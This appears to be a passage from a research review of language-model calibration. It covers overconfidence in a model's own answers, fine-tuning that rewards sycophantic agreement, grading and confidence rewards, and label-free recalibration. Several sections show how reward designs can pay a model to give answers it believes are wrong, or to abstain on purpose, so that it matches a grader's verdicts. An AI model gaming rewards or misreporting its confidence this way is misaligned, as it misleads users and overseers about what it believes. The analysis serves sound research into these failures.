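Xie and colleagues say GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but neither method raised ECE above its starting value. The released model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment mainly shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration afterwards. The training data included questions about whether the model's own answers were correct, so log loss scored almost exactly what the test measured. The benchmarks' answer keys determined which answers counted as correct. If a supervisor had judged them instead, training would have calibrated the model to the supervisor's judgments.

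*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on exam questions. The average expected calibration error was 0.06 for the base versions and 0.19 for the instruction-tuned versions, rising to 0.22 when the prompt used the usual chat format. The researchers then showed each instruction-tuned model a question with a proposed answer, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. Depending on how they asked, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own.

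Calibration was generally better when the answer came from the user, so an estimate of p taken from a model's comments on its own answers may be much too high. A rational model might give different probabilities in the two cases, because who proposed an answer can be evidence about whether it is right. That explanation is less likely here, because the researchers presented all four options in turn, including the three wrong ones. Simple sycophancy would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers.

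Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, rewarded the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for agreeing with planted wrong answers and for sounding certain. Expected calibration error (ECE) on 1,000 exam questions rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference well within chance (p = 0.38), so the result doesn't support the collapse named in the title. The training may have been too weak, since before it the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The test questions also apparently contained no planted answers. A model that predicts what a user wants to hear could stay calibrated on such questions and become miscalibrated only when a user states an opinion.

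There is little published evidence on how well calibrated the most widely used models are. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed nine technical reports and model cards, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Part of the overconfidence may come from how developers grade answers. Kalai and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

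The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), then answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being marked correct is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, so a model with a 60% chance of being marked correct has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 if it answers.

The threshold applies to the grader's verdict. In the code example, a grader with the true answer gives "it works" an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6. With the hasty reader as grader, "it works" has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, and "it fails" has 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. The penalty stops the model from guessing about the reader's verdict, but still rewards the model for giving the answer it believes is wrong.

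### Rewards for stated confidence

A developer can also have the model state a confidence c with each answer and reward it for calibration. A Brier score for c is proper, but used alone it can favor wrong answers. If an answer has probability π of being marked correct, the best confidence is c = π, which scores −π(1 − π) on average. This is highest when π is 0 or 1, so a model that is unsure of the right answer scores best by giving one that is sure to be marked wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

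Damani and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a reward for being correct:

- 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is correct
- −c² if it is wrong.

The best confidence is still π, but the expected reward is now π − π(1 − π) = π². This rises with π, so the model does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be correct and stating its confidence accurately.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards have both properties. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Stating the true probability is optimal if f rises and g falls with c, with slopes in the ratio

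f′(c)/g′(c) = −(1 − c)/c.

The model also has no reason to answer wrongly on purpose if f is at least as large as g when c is close to zero. Apart from a starting bonus, every such reward is a weighted average of Kalai and colleagues' tests over different thresholds t. Weights of 2(1 − t) give Damani and colleagues' reward. Schervish similarly describes proper losses as weighted sums of penalties over thresholds.

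Tan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. One dataset gave the model documents to answer from, with two of the documents removed at random, so that some questions became much harder. The accuracies were:

| Reward | Expected reward at the best confidence | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | π | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier score only | −π(1 − π) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
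| Correctness plus twice the Brier score | π(2π − 1) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus Brier score | π² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

The Brier terms are negative because these are rewards. When the reward subtracts twice the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher expected reward whenever π is below one half. This fits the pattern in the table, where accuracy fell by about 15% of its correctness-only level on easy questions, 45% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. Some models trained with such rewards answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The same reward barely reduced accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. On the first set, training for correctness alone left the model overconfident, while training for correctness plus the Brier score left it well calibrated.

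The theory assumes that every question has a well-defined correct answer, and the datasets' answers supplied the verdicts. The researchers mention that grading errors may affect the model's confidence. If those errors are predictable, the effect is easy to calculate. Let π be the probability that a supervisor approves the answer, as in reinforcement learning from human approval, and suppose the verdict does not depend on the stated confidence. Damani and colleagues' reward then pays the model to choose the answer with the highest approval rate and to state that rate as its confidence. For the code with the odd-looking line, the expected rewards by the model's own estimate are:

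| Answer and stated confidence | Grader who knows the truth | Hasty reader |
|---|---|---|
| "It works", 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.45 |
| "It works", 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| "It fails", 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| "It fails", 0.8 | −0.48 | 0.64 |

With the hasty reader, the model's best policy is to say "it fails" with 80% confidence. The reader approves this answer 80% of the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated to the reader's verdicts, even though it estimates that the answer has only a 10% chance of being right. Every reward in Tan and colleagues' family has this problem, because the formula includes the verdict only as "correct" or "wrong".

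### Recalibration after training

A developer can instead leave the model unchanged and adjust its reports afterwards. Using some true labels, they can measure how often statements reported at each probability are true, and replace the report with that frequency. This can correct some supervisor errors even if nobody has measured the error rates. Suppose, as before, that a supervisor rejects 40% of working code and never passes broken code. A model that is 80% sure that code works reports 0.48 after training. If its beliefs are calibrated, the developer would find that 80% of code with that report works.

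In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Song and colleagues (2026) use a weaker but better calibrated model to adjust a strong model's reports without true labels. In their example, the strong model gives a 10% probability to half the cases and 70% to the other half, while the weak model gives 50% every time. If the weak model is calibrated, the predicted outcome must occur in half of all cases. The strong model's reports average 40%, so at least one of the models must be miscalibrated.

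The method changes the strong model's reports as little as possible while removing the contradiction, measured by the Bregman divergence of the chosen loss. Under the Brier score, the reports become 20% and 80%. If the weak model is calibrated, this lowers the expected loss by 0.01 regardless of the true frequencies in the two groups. The method preserves the strong model's distinction between the groups, whereas training the strong model to match the weak one would erase that distinction. Kong and colleagues prove that such a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when no pattern of outcomes could make both models calibrated.

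They used base models to correct their instruction-tuned counterparts on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Temperature scaling, the comparison method, uses true labels to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. The calibration errors were:

| Questions | Model | Instruction-tuned | Corrected without labels | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (exams) | Qwen3-8B | 0.125 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
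| MMLU-Redux | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.242 | 0.168 | 0.035 |
| MMLU-Redux | Ministral-3-8B | 0.163 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| CommonsenseQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.139 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| CommonsenseQA | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.200 | 0.029 | 0.094 |
| CommonsenseQA | Ministral-3-8B | 0.168 | 0.030 | 0.074 |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The correction beat temperature scaling in every CommonsenseQA comparison but did worse in every MMLU-Redux comparison, so true labels still helped on some questions.

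This method relies on the weak model's assumed calibration instead of a grader's marks. If the weak model learned from a supervisor's labels, it may be calibrated to the supervisor rather than to the truth. Suppose the strong model's 10% and 70% are exactly right, and the weak model says 50% because the supervisor labels half of the cases true. Changing the strong model's reports to 20% and 80% then raises its Brier score against the truth by 0.01. Kong and colleagues show that the method still helps with an imperfect reference, here the weak model, if the gain from removing the contradiction is larger than the reference's error.

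Like temperature scaling, the method uses only the strong model's reports. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a model to report a probability of 0.2 both for the working code with the odd-looking line and for code that is probably broken. A correction based only on these reports gives both pieces the same new probability, even if the model still has the information to tell which one works.
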